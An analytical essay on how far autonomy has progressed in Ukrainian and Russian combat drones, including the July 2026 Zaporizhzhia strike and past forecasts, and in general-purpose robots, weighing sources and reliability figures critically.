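Most of the numbers on navigation come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study that Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. When software took over the flight, including the final approach, the share of drones that reached their target rose from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Units then needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which is consistent with those rates. Success here means landing within a reasonable distance of the target, a looser standard than hitting a particular point on it.

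Soldiers who had tried AI targeting were often less impressed with it than the people who sold it. A pilot told Euromaidan Press in September 2025 that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly on vehicles moving over rough ground. A drone commander said that it made errors around trees and could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. His unit had recently used it only on targets that a first drone had already hit, because it worked best on something visibly burning.

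Ukrainian units began using AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but by June they had mostly lost interest because a company had sold cheap kits without training and the kits performed badly. That year the army bought 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine built.

Detection and classification have improved. Bondar's 2025 study reports that recognition range rose from 300 metres in earlier software to about one kilometre on average in combat, and two kilometres in ideal conditions. But in April 2026 an officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that the software still missed "quite a lot of stuff" that good pilots could see, including in footage of tanks in fields (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). A soldier quoted in Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it,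 hit it", 2026) reports the opposite, saying the AI picks out targets a kilometre away that a pilot may not see at all. These accounts can both be right, since a detector may find distant objects on open ground and still miss near ones under trees.

A German developer told Euromaidan Press that its model identified Russian vehicles with more than 80 per cent certainty. This figure is the confidence score the program assigns to an object it has detected, which can differ widely from the share of its identifications that are correct. It also does not account for vehicles the program missed.

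For most of the war, operators have selected targets themselves. They pick an object on the screen, and the drone follows it and flies into it even if the radio link fails. People also have to assess the strike, partly because a drone that explodes on its target can't observe the result.

Joining the functions together is harder than building any one of them. If each of the six worked 90 per cent of the time and they failed independently, a complete attack would succeed about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). An operator can correct many of these failures, for example by steering towards a tank that the software has missed. Good results from drones with one or two automated functions are therefore a poor guide to how a drone would perform with all six. The head of an American company that makes navigation software for Ukrainian drones told Euromaidan Press that matching the camera's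 view to stored images was "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well".

### Findings before the July strike

Bondar's 2025 study concluded that autonomy was not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield, mainly because AI was not good enough. It used a demanding standard, under which an autonomous system had to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. The study also found that Ukrainians often said "autonomous" when they meant only "unmanned", which explains some of the more enthusiastic claims from that period. Bondar also told Nover, for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that there were no "killer robots" at the front yet.

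In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a Ukrainian test two years earlier in which developers set drones to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town in eastern Ukraine. Ten drones reportedly cut their radio links, searched for targets and attacked without anyone approving the targets. People then flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

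The only source for the account is the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose industry would profit from it. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person. If the account is accurate, the drones still had an easier task than most, because everything in the area counted as a target. The software would have needed to detect a person or a truck but not to work out whose side they were on, since commanders had made that judgement when they drew the area's boundary.

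The evidence on the Russian side is stronger because Ukrainians have recovered the machines. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) judged in April that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians had found a computer in it powerful enough to run recognition software, but no equipment for an operator to control it. In combat, the drones flew through jamming, appeared to choose their own targets, and used markings painted on them to stay in groups. Bondar described this as "functional independence at the tactical edge" rather than comprehensive autonomy.

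The study also found that Russia had made no breakthrough in advanced AI and that its developers had adapted freely available Western and Chinese models. Of the 705 AI-related components that Ukrainians had recovered from Russian drones and identified, more than half came from American companies, and most were ordinary commercial electronics. A forecaster in 2012 who waited for a scientific advance, or for a rich country to finish a weapons programme, would have been using the wrong indicators.

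Manufacturers' announcements would also have misled a forecaster. In 2021 Kronshtadt, a Russian maker of large drones, presented a concept for an aircraft that would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. Three years later the company was showing a new airframe for the same aircraft, and Bondar found no sign that anyone had used the swarm in combat. Since Russia readily sends half-finished systems to the front, the lack of any sign is fairly good evidence that the swarm didn't work.

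Also in April 2026, Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. It defined such a weapon as a single machine that navigates and then detects, selects and strikes targets without a pilot. One interviewee, a drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard, partly disagreed, saying both sides had the capability but weren't using it widely. That summer, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande called the V2U the closest anyone had come to autonomy from start to finish.

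### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that Ukrainian investigators had concluded that the drone responsible chose its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the investigators' reasons.

The recovered drones, a cheap type called the Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for an operator to communicate with them. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage. The Russians hadn't encrypted the contents, so investigators could see the stored terrain images that the drone used to stay on course. They said the program also showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. They concluded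 that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it looks for an object it recognises, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that operators had directed the drone to the petrol station.

The drone missed and crashed into a wall, and the debris killed the three people, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

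The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weaker evidence that it selected a target, because a drone that follows stored pictures to a fixed point also needs no antenna. The Nvidia chips in its computer are also inconclusive. Bondar told The New York Times that they were the best evidence of Russian experiments with AI, but Nvidia replied that they have many uses, and navigation by camera is one of them. The case for target selection depends mostly on the drone's program, but the press accounts give only the investigators' description of it.

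Investigators examined different drones from the one that killed people. Reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two drones with Nvidia computers inside, but the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. Tu.no says the analysed computers came from drones that had not exploded. One can reasonably infer that the fatal drone carried the same program, since it flew in the same campaign and Ukraine had found similar machines before. Concluding that the program picked out a tank on that flight and then missed it requires a further inference, because a drone heading for a preset point could have hit the same wall.

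The investigators are probably right. Their account agrees with what Bondar had written about the V2U three months earlier, although that study also relied on Ukrainian technical analysis, so the two are not fully independent. The claim that these were the first such deaths is more doubtful. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe Russia had not previously killed anyone without a human in the loop. But Bondar's April report already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, though "casualties" may mean only the wounded. The Ukrainian test, if it happened, killed soldiers two years earlier.

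### Why two opposite findings can both be right

The findings about the July strike came out after Bondar and Mande judged that nobody had fielded full autonomy, but the strike does not refute their judgement. Their strict definition requires a machine that works out for itself how to achieve a goal. People had chosen the Zaporizhzhia drone's destination and programmed its course, and it had only one way of attacking, so it met at most part of that definition.

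The Pentagon's test is only whether the operator or the weapon selected the target. By the investigators' account, the weapon did, because the drone was trained to recognise a kind of object and attack whichever example it found. Under the directive, that counts as selection by the weapon. One could argue that the drone was semi-autonomous because the operator had selected the petrol station and the drone only chose where to hit it, as a guided missile might aim for a ship's engine room. That argument would be convincing if the program had contained an image of one particular tank at the station.

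So the July strike probably used a fully autonomous weapon in the usual sense, but that weapon could not run a whole attack when given only a goal.

The strike shows that such drones have been used in combat, but it is poor evidence that they work reliably, which neither definition requires. Some of the drones in the attack failed to explode, and the one that killed people missed its target. Nobody outside Russia knows how many such drones have flown or what share of them found a proper target.

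An army can tolerate more misses than a taxi company can tolerate crashes, because it can send more than one drone at a target. If each drone has a 75 per cent chance of hitting, two drones give a 94 per cent chance of at least one hit. But sending more drones also makes it more likely that one will attack the wrong target, which is why the dispute over reliability and the laws of war is more about mistaken attacks than about misses.

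Both sides were still experimenting with autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026. Ukraine said Russia had been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

### Ground robots

Ground robots have become common in Ukraine, but they are not autonomous. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) reports that the robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, or about 240 a day. That spring, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had taken a Russian position with ground robots and drones and no infantry. The Russian soldiers surrendered, and Zelenskyy said Ukraine had no casualties. Zaluzhnyi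 had already said in February that robots were "conducting assaults" and capturing soldiers, according to The National's *Ukraine front line reduced to robotic kill zone says general sacked* (2026).

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and the surviving ones returned to Ukrainian lines. The 2025 CSIS study found that operators controlled the machines remotely throughout. The Decoder cites Lyptsi to warn against assuming that the 2026 operation was autonomous. The warning is sensible, but the Lyptsi attack took place about sixteen months earlier and isn't direct evidence of how operators controlled the comparable robots used in 2026.

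The mission count therefore measures demand for unmanned machines but is very weak evidence of what they can do alone. Remote control was enough to make them useful, mainly because it spares soldiers from crossing open ground watched by enemy drones. The machines were widely used before they were fully autonomous, whereas driverless taxis were of little use until they could operate without a driver.

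CSIS listed swarms and extending autonomy from the air to the ground as the two main challenges ahead, and found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun work on autonomous navigation for ground robots. Some of the reasons are physical. A drone above the treetops meets few obstacles, and its camera covers a wide area that it can match against stored aerial images. A ground robot's camera may be only half a metre up, where nearby bushes often block its view. The robot also has to detect whether mud will bear its weight, whether a ditch is too deep and whether tall grass hides wire or a crater. Stored maps can go out of date because shelling changes the route between trips.

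Attack drones and ground robots also do different jobs. A one-way attack drone only has to work for minutes, until it explodes. A ground robot that carries ammunition forward or a wounded soldier back must complete a long series of movements, often in both directions, and one mistake can leave it stuck. Somebody then has to rescue it, perhaps under fire, or abandon it with its load. An autonomous ground robot would therefore need a much lower failure rate per minute than an attack drone before a unit would trust it.

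Ground robots, like cars, can stop and wait, and moving slowly gives them more time to process what they see. This helps less at the front than in a warehouse, because a stationary robot is easy to hit.

### How jamming works in both directions

Jamming blocks the operator's commands, the drone's video and satellite navigation. The most direct remedy is a drone that needs no link, which is why Bondar lists jamming, the loss of GPS and heavy losses as the pressures that moved Russia beyond remote control. Peacetime armies faced no comparable pressure to develop such drones quickly.

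Jamming created demand for autonomy, but for a year or two a simpler technology met much of it. In 2024 Russia began flying drones that trail a long optical fibre, so the pilot keeps control despite radio jamming. It used them in retaking most of the territory Ukraine had seized in Russia's Kursk region. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian AI executive, told Euromaidan Press that fibre turned out to be "far more effective than AI-based targeting". The cables have drawbacks, however, and each drone still needs a pilot.

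Jamming also causes problems for autonomous drones. Without GPS, a drone must find its position by other means, usually by comparing the ground below with stored images, and it can get lost if snow has fallen since the images were taken. It must also do all its computing on board, since it can't use a remote computer. A better processor adds weight, cost and power consumption to a machine that will probably fly only once.

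A jammed drone can't ask a remote worker for help, as a Waymo can. Developers of driverless cars watched the intervention rate fall over many years while people stepped in when the software failed. A drone that its operator can't reach has an intervention rate of zero from its first flight, whether or not it is ready, so forecasters can't use a falling rate to track progress. Its failures may also go unseen. Small Wars Journal points out that such a weapon may leave no video and no operator's log. Without those records, an unlawful attack is hard to investigate, and developers lack the recordings they need to improve the software.

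Enemy countermeasures also change what an autonomous drone must be able to do. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, Russians painted their aircraft differently and laid tyres on them so that recognition software would not match them to its stored images. Developers have to keep retraining their models on new footage, and some never catch up. Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at Ukraine's government defence-technology accelerator, said in 2025 that the share of drones reaching their targets was constantly falling, even as the drones improved. An autonomous drone that is dependable in March may be useless in June, whereas a driverless car that is safe on a given street this year will probably be safe there next year. A claim that autonomy is technically feasible in war must therefore specify the opponent and the date as well as the task.

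### How the forecasts did

The scores in the table are as of early December 2026 and rely on the investigators' account of the July strike. The table gives the Zaluzhnyi forecast as it circulated in the press.

| Forecast | If the weapon must select and engage targets | If it must run the whole attack from a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Experts cited by Human Rights Watch, 2012: within 20 to 30 years | Came true at least six years before the range | Open until 2042 |
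| Open letter, 2015: years, not decades | Right, after 11 years | Open, and wrong if nothing arrives by about 2035 |
| British defence ministry, reported in 2016: probably feasible for some air and naval uses | Right for the air | Too early |
| Zaluzhnyi as the press quoted him, 2025: by 2027 | Right, about a year early | Open, but unlikely |

The 2012 experts' forecast that fully autonomous weapons would arrive "within 20 to 30 years" was least accurate under the definition Human Rights Watch itself used. The forecast was literally true, since such weapons took 14 years, but anyone who planned around 2032 would have been late. If the 2024 test near Chasiv Yar took place as described, they took only about 12 years. If the Israeli Harpy counts, as Just Security thinks it arguably does, they had already existed for two decades when the forecast was made. But Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012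 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so it must have had in mind something more capable than a drone that homes in on radar signals.

The open letter's forecast did well partly because "years, not decades" was vague enough to cover anything from two years to nearly twenty. It was still more useful than the 2012 range, because governments could tell from it that they had less than a generation.

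The Harpy supports the British ministry's forecast, since hunting radars from the air seems to be the sort of limited use the ministry meant. Evidence for the naval half of the forecast is weaker. Ukraine's explosive sea drones have destroyed much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but they mostly depend on a link to an operator, as CSIS says uncrewed vessels generally do, so their success is evidence that remote control works at sea.

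Zaluzhnyi wrote that people might be wholly or partly removed from decisions about targets, and this has probably happened in a few attacks. He did not predict it for 2027; his dated forecast was about movement at the front.

The remaining unsettled forecasts are about wide use. In April 2026 the National Guard developer expected adoption to increase within 18 months, or by about October 2027. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within the next few years. In 2025 Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, expected real combat robots within a decade. Only McAuliffe gives a number of drones that could be checked. None of the three says how often the machines would have to find the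 right target, and an army under enough pressure may field thousands of them before anyone knows how often they do.

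## General-purpose robots in factories and homes

A *general-purpose robot* can do many different physical tasks, including ones nobody specifically programmed it to do. A driverless car, by contrast, only has to drive, and an attack drone only has to find and hit a target. The target dates in most forecasts about general-purpose robots have not yet passed, so the best evidence is how well the robots currently do particular jobs.

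The number of robots in factories is a poor guide to progress in autonomy, because most industrial robots repeat a fixed routine, such as welding the same joint on thousands of car frames. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, excludes those machines and covers robots that perceive their surroundings and act without human control. In February 2026 such robots were already delivering food, inspecting underwater pipes and moving goods around warehouses. They were also picking and unloading items in warehouses, which roboticists said they did with over 99 per cent reliability. Most other manual tasks were still at the laboratory stage. One reason is that reaching for a glass requires more precision than crossing a room, where a robot can safely be ten centimetres off course.

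### From camera image to movement

Much recent progress has come from *robot foundation models*, large neural networks that are trained on varied robot, video and text data and turn images and instructions into movements. Google built an early one, RT-2, in 2023. The researchers started with a language model that could already interpret pictures and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

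The resulting model, which engineers call a *vision-language-action model*, works in a loop. It receives the latest picture from the robot's camera and a written instruction, such as to move a banana to the number 3. It then outputs a short string of numbers for the position and angle of the gripper at the end of the arm. Motors move the gripper there, the camera takes another picture, and the loop repeats. The model has already learned from text and images what a banana looks like, so the demonstrations mainly have to teach it how to move.

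The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second, which is too slow to catch a slipping cup. Newer models output a short sequence of movements at a time, so the arm can keep moving while the network computes the next ones. Many humanoids also divide the work between two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). One plans the whole task, and the other turns the plan into movements.

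In September 2026 a general language model proved able to do both jobs. OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra mainly for work on computers, but the model could also specify gripper positions directly, and it briefly ranked above the specialised models on the robot-control benchmark RoboDojo. Williams also notes that it pauses for seconds before each movement and is far too large to run on board, so a robot that lost its internet connection would need a smaller model as a backup. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that this kind of control may be less reliable than established robot software, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. In tests by Anthropic, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but did much better when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot.

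### The missing training data

Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but manual work has left no comparable record. A video of someone folding a shirt shows where the hands go, but not how hard the fingers press or which motor commands would make a robot do the same.

Robotics companies have to make much of their own training data. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes the usual method, in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control and engineers train a model on the recordings. Google DeepMind combined such recordings with videos and simulations for Gemini Robotics 2, its July 2026 model. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* notes that AI models still can't do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training.

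In the journal Science Robotics in August 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the gap in training data between language models and robots. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. At 240 words a minute without stopping, that is about 12.6 trillion words, roughly the size of a large training set. By comparison, RT-2's 130,000 demonstrations would last about three months at a minute each.

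Amounts of text and movement data are not directly comparable, and nobody knows how much movement data a robot needs. It may need much less data than a language model does, because a robot's foundation model starts with what it has learned from text and pictures. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison in which a pretrained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task, across 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A few hours of extra data can evidently teach a robot a new skill, but not yet make it reliable at that skill. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, collected less than nine hours of extra data for most of the chores in an informal test known as the Robot Olympics, and its robots then succeeded about 52 per cent of the time.

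### Four tests from late 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026. Its best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. There, an Apollo 2 humanoid, built by the American company Apptronik, moved loose metal brackets from a bin into the right containers with a 96 per cent success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while a second Google model kept track of the job.

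Apptronik's chief executive said that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line, after a few weeks of extra training, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch. That is encouraging, since many robots do well only in the laboratory. But Google did not disclose the number or length of its trials, or the speed of the line, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes. The reported 96 per cent success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 trials or 960 in 1,000. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 per cent to nearly 100 in the first case, but only between about 95 and 97 in the second.

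A 4 per cent failure rate is also high for a factory. If the robot handled two brackets a minute, it would fail about five times an hour, and a person would have to deal with each failure. Mercedes-Benz and Google call the project a proof of concept, which seems accurate.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers a wider range of work, but only in simulation. The benchmarking firm gave general language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, fully succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2.

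The average combines very different success rates across tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and these three tasks accounted for about half its successes. It succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven. All the models could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages in its way. But they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

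XDOF, a company that builds robot infrastructure, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on real two-armed robots. Six workstations ran 16 tasks 30 times each, and people labelled each failed grasp and collision, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. The model succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Over 480 trials, chance accounts for only about four percentage points either way, too little to explain the improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid attempts.

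Robots still cannot complete most of the hardest tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully finished one in ten of the most difficult real-robot tasks in a RoboDojo benchmark. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing.

### Hands and touch

Google DeepMind also tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory. 智东西 lists the success rates for some of the harder tasks.

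| Task | Earlier baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The zeros probably exaggerate the speed of progress. Gemini Robotics 2 had already reached 32 per cent on a dustpan task in July, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, so the November baseline was presumably an older model or a harder version of the task. The July results also show which movements are difficult. The robot could unscrew a light bulb 92 per cent of the time but could screw one in, which requires lining up the thread first, only 36 per cent of the time.

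People do that largely by touch. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose car forecasts appear above (Fortune, 2025). When a glass begins to slip, the person holding it feels the movement and tightens their grip before they could see it. A robot's fingers often block its camera's view of the contact. Researchers at the University of Oxford similarly argue that machines will not become competent in the physical world if they rarely experience it through touch.

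Robots have nevertheless done more with cameras alone than many roboticists expected. The designer of the Robot Olympics included turning a key and spreading peanut butter because he thought they would require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations, and the designer told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. However, the robot took about five times as long as a person to turn the key. Rivière and Denain also noticed that it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks.

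Vision alone seems to be enough for a first demonstration of many hand skills, but perhaps not for dependable work. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that picks up anything from books to bags of sweets, has force sensors and is one of the few such robots in commercial use.

### Unfamiliar rooms and objects

A robot that can fold one company's towels may be unable to fold a household's jeans. Rivière and Denain consider this difficulty with new objects and settings the main obstacle to wider use. They found that most companies demonstrate their robots only with the objects and in the rooms used for training.

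Physical Intelligence has the strongest evidence against the pattern. It trained one model on data from about 104 homes, and the robot then tidied bedrooms in new homes almost as well as a model that had trained in those homes. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar garments in a new home. The company reports 95 per cent success on T-shirts and shorts and 75 per cent on harder items such as jeans. But the bedroom robot often failed on its first try, and few tests have covered other kinds of variation, such as dried food on a plate, an almost full dishwasher or an unfamiliar control panel.

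Factories can avoid most of this by keeping the objects and their positions the same. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claims 99 per cent reliability for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs, a job that is usually very difficult for robots. The cables and sockets hardly vary, so this success rate is weak evidence about homes, where a robot would need to handle new objects without being retrained.

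Moving a skill to a different robot has become easier. Google DeepMind (2026) says its smaller Gemini Robotics model, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data.

### Long tasks and recovery from mistakes

Because errors compound, ten independent steps at 96 per cent succeed together only 66 per cent of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), and fifty steps at 99 per cent succeed about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). To finish a fifty-step job 99 per cent of the time, the robot needs a success rate per step of

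0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.9998

or about 99.98 per cent, which allows one failure in 5,000 steps. If the Mercedes-Benz figure applies to each bracket, a third of all ten-bracket trays would contain a mistake.

Robots find it much easier to repeat a short task for hours than to complete a long task with many dependent steps. DYNA Robotics, an American start-up, ran a robot for 24 hours while it folded more than 850 napkins, with 99.4 per cent success and no human help. A badly folded napkin doesn't affect the next one, so errors don't compound. In cleaning a kitchen, later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, the plates must be in the dishwasher before anyone can wipe the counter underneath them. Rivière and Denain found no robot that could clean a whole kitchen, although several could do parts of the job.

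Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 can automate chores with hundreds of steps. A robot that could not correct mistakes would need a 99.95 per cent success rate per step to finish a 200-step chore nine times in ten. That is far above the July success rates for difficult hand movements, so either most steps are very easy or the robot recovers from many of its failures.

Robots can complete long jobs much more often if they notice and retry failed steps. Suppose a robot completes each step with probability *p*, notices a share *d* of its failures, and retries each of those once. Its success rate per step rises to *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*. With *p* at 96 per cent and *d* at 90 per cent, that is 99.5 per cent, which raises the success rate of a ten-step job from 66 to about 95 per cent. With the same *d*, the fifty-step job at 99 per cent per step improves from 61 to about 95 per cent. For long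 jobs, the ability to notice and retry failed steps may therefore matter more than a slightly lower failure rate.

Some robots already recover well from mistakes. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, published an hour of unedited footage in which a robot sorted packages with about 95 per cent accuracy and recovered from occasional difficulties without a prolonged failure. In a demonstration by the start-up Skild AI, a robot straightened earphones that it had put into their case at the wrong angle.

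The calculation is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. A robot that can't see a black sock on a dark floor will probably miss it again. Trying again also can't fix some mistakes, such as breaking a glass or overcooking a steak.

### Safety near people and battery life

Gemini Robotics 2.5 adjusts its movements during a task to avoid nearby hazards. According to 智东西, this raised the robot's rate of safely completed tasks by 33 per cent near obstacles and 43 per cent near people. Those gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 43 per cent improvement could mean going from 35 to 50 per cent or from 65 to 93. Neither final rate would be acceptable for a robot that works beside a child.

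Dangerous instructions are a separate risk. Google tested whether its models would resist harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model that Google uses in robot development, resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier robot-planning model. 凤凰网科技 stresses that the score is for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5.

Walking robots can also hurt people by falling over. A 70-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres releases about 550 joules, as much as a 5.6-kilogram weight dropped from ten metres. Brooks argues that today's full-size humanoids make this worse because they have stiff structures and use a lot of energy to stay balanced (summarised in Robotics and Automation News, 2025). He advises people to stay at least three metres away from one that is walking. Wheels solve much of the problem on flat floors, but not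 on stairs.

Batteries limit how long robots can work away from a charger. The best four-legged robots last about two hours, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough or sloping ground. Slow robots need to work long hours to be worth having. Figure's package sorter was about four times slower than an average worker, so 20 hours of its work a day would match five hours of a person's. A factory can swap batteries or plug the robot in, and a home robot can recharge between chores, so battery life is a smaller obstacle indoors than unreliable hands.

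### Home robots and their remote operators

Some home robots have gone on sale before they can do housework alone. The Norwegian-American company 1X launched Neo, a humanoid that costs $20,000 or about $500 a month, in October 2025. It told buyers that an employee could take control remotely for chores the robot had not learned. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried Neo before the launch, an operator controlled it during every chore she saw. Rivière and Denain judged that Neo's plant-watering demonstration did not appear autonomous either.

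Loki Robotics makes cleaning robots for campuses and offices. The company says the robots worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required remote control. This does not show how often operators had to intervene, and Rivière and Denain found little public data on how the robots performed.

The need for operators makes sales a poor measure of autonomy, as with the ground robots in Ukraine. But operators also help reduce that need, because each time one takes over, the robot records a demonstration of how to handle a situation that its software could not.

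### Five years, or much longer

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median estimate for robots able to run a household by themselves was about five years, or 2030. He expects a feedback loop to start once robots do a few jobs well enough for customers to want them. The working robots would record their successes and failures, engineers would train better models on those recordings, and the better models would attract more customers. For Levine, the important quantity is how much data it takes to start this loop, which may be far less than language models needed.

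The size of the fleet determines how quickly such a loop could close Goldberg's gap. If 10,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would record about 8,300 years of data annually and reach 100,000 years of data in 12 years. A fleet of 100,000 would take a little over one year, but customers will not buy that many robots until the robots are useful.

The loop in which working robots produce data for training better ones has arguably started, but with very repetitive work. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. After the first few thousand towels, data from another one probably does little to help a robot fold jeans, and almost nothing to help it handle dishes.

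Goldberg was much more pessimistic about dates. When his article came out, he said the humanoid workers that some companies were promising would not arrive within ten years. He proposes using conventional engineering, based on explicit geometry, physics and control theory, to make robots useful now so that they can collect data as they work, much as Waymo's cars have done. Goldberg and Levine agree that working robots will supply the missing data. They disagree mainly about how much data the robots need and how soon learned skills will be good enough to sell.

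Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, doubts that more data of the current kind would help. He argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded because engineers first designed careful ways to structure the raw data. Robots have nothing comparable for touch, so he thinks companies that train them on videos are collecting the wrong data. He expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models. In his January 2026 scorecard, he predicted that deployed robots would still be far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

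Brooks's prediction concerns robots in use, so it could still be right even though robots with cameras keep doing things that were supposed to need touch. A robot that turns one familiar key about half the time does not refute it, but one that could open most front doors on most tries would be strong evidence against it.

Levine's forecast could also come true even if Brooks is right about hands. Robots with clumsy grippers might run most of a household if they were good at recovering from mistakes and owners switched to sturdier dishes. Levine has argued that household robots should progress faster than self-driving cars did, since a robot that drops a shirt can pick it up and learn from the error. This argument is convincing for laundry but much less so for handling hot pans, managing medicines or helping someone out of the bath, which are also part of running many households.

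All three have a commercial interest in their answers. Levine's company makes robot foundation models, Goldberg co-founded a company that uses his engineering approach to sort parcels, and Brooks co-founded one that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

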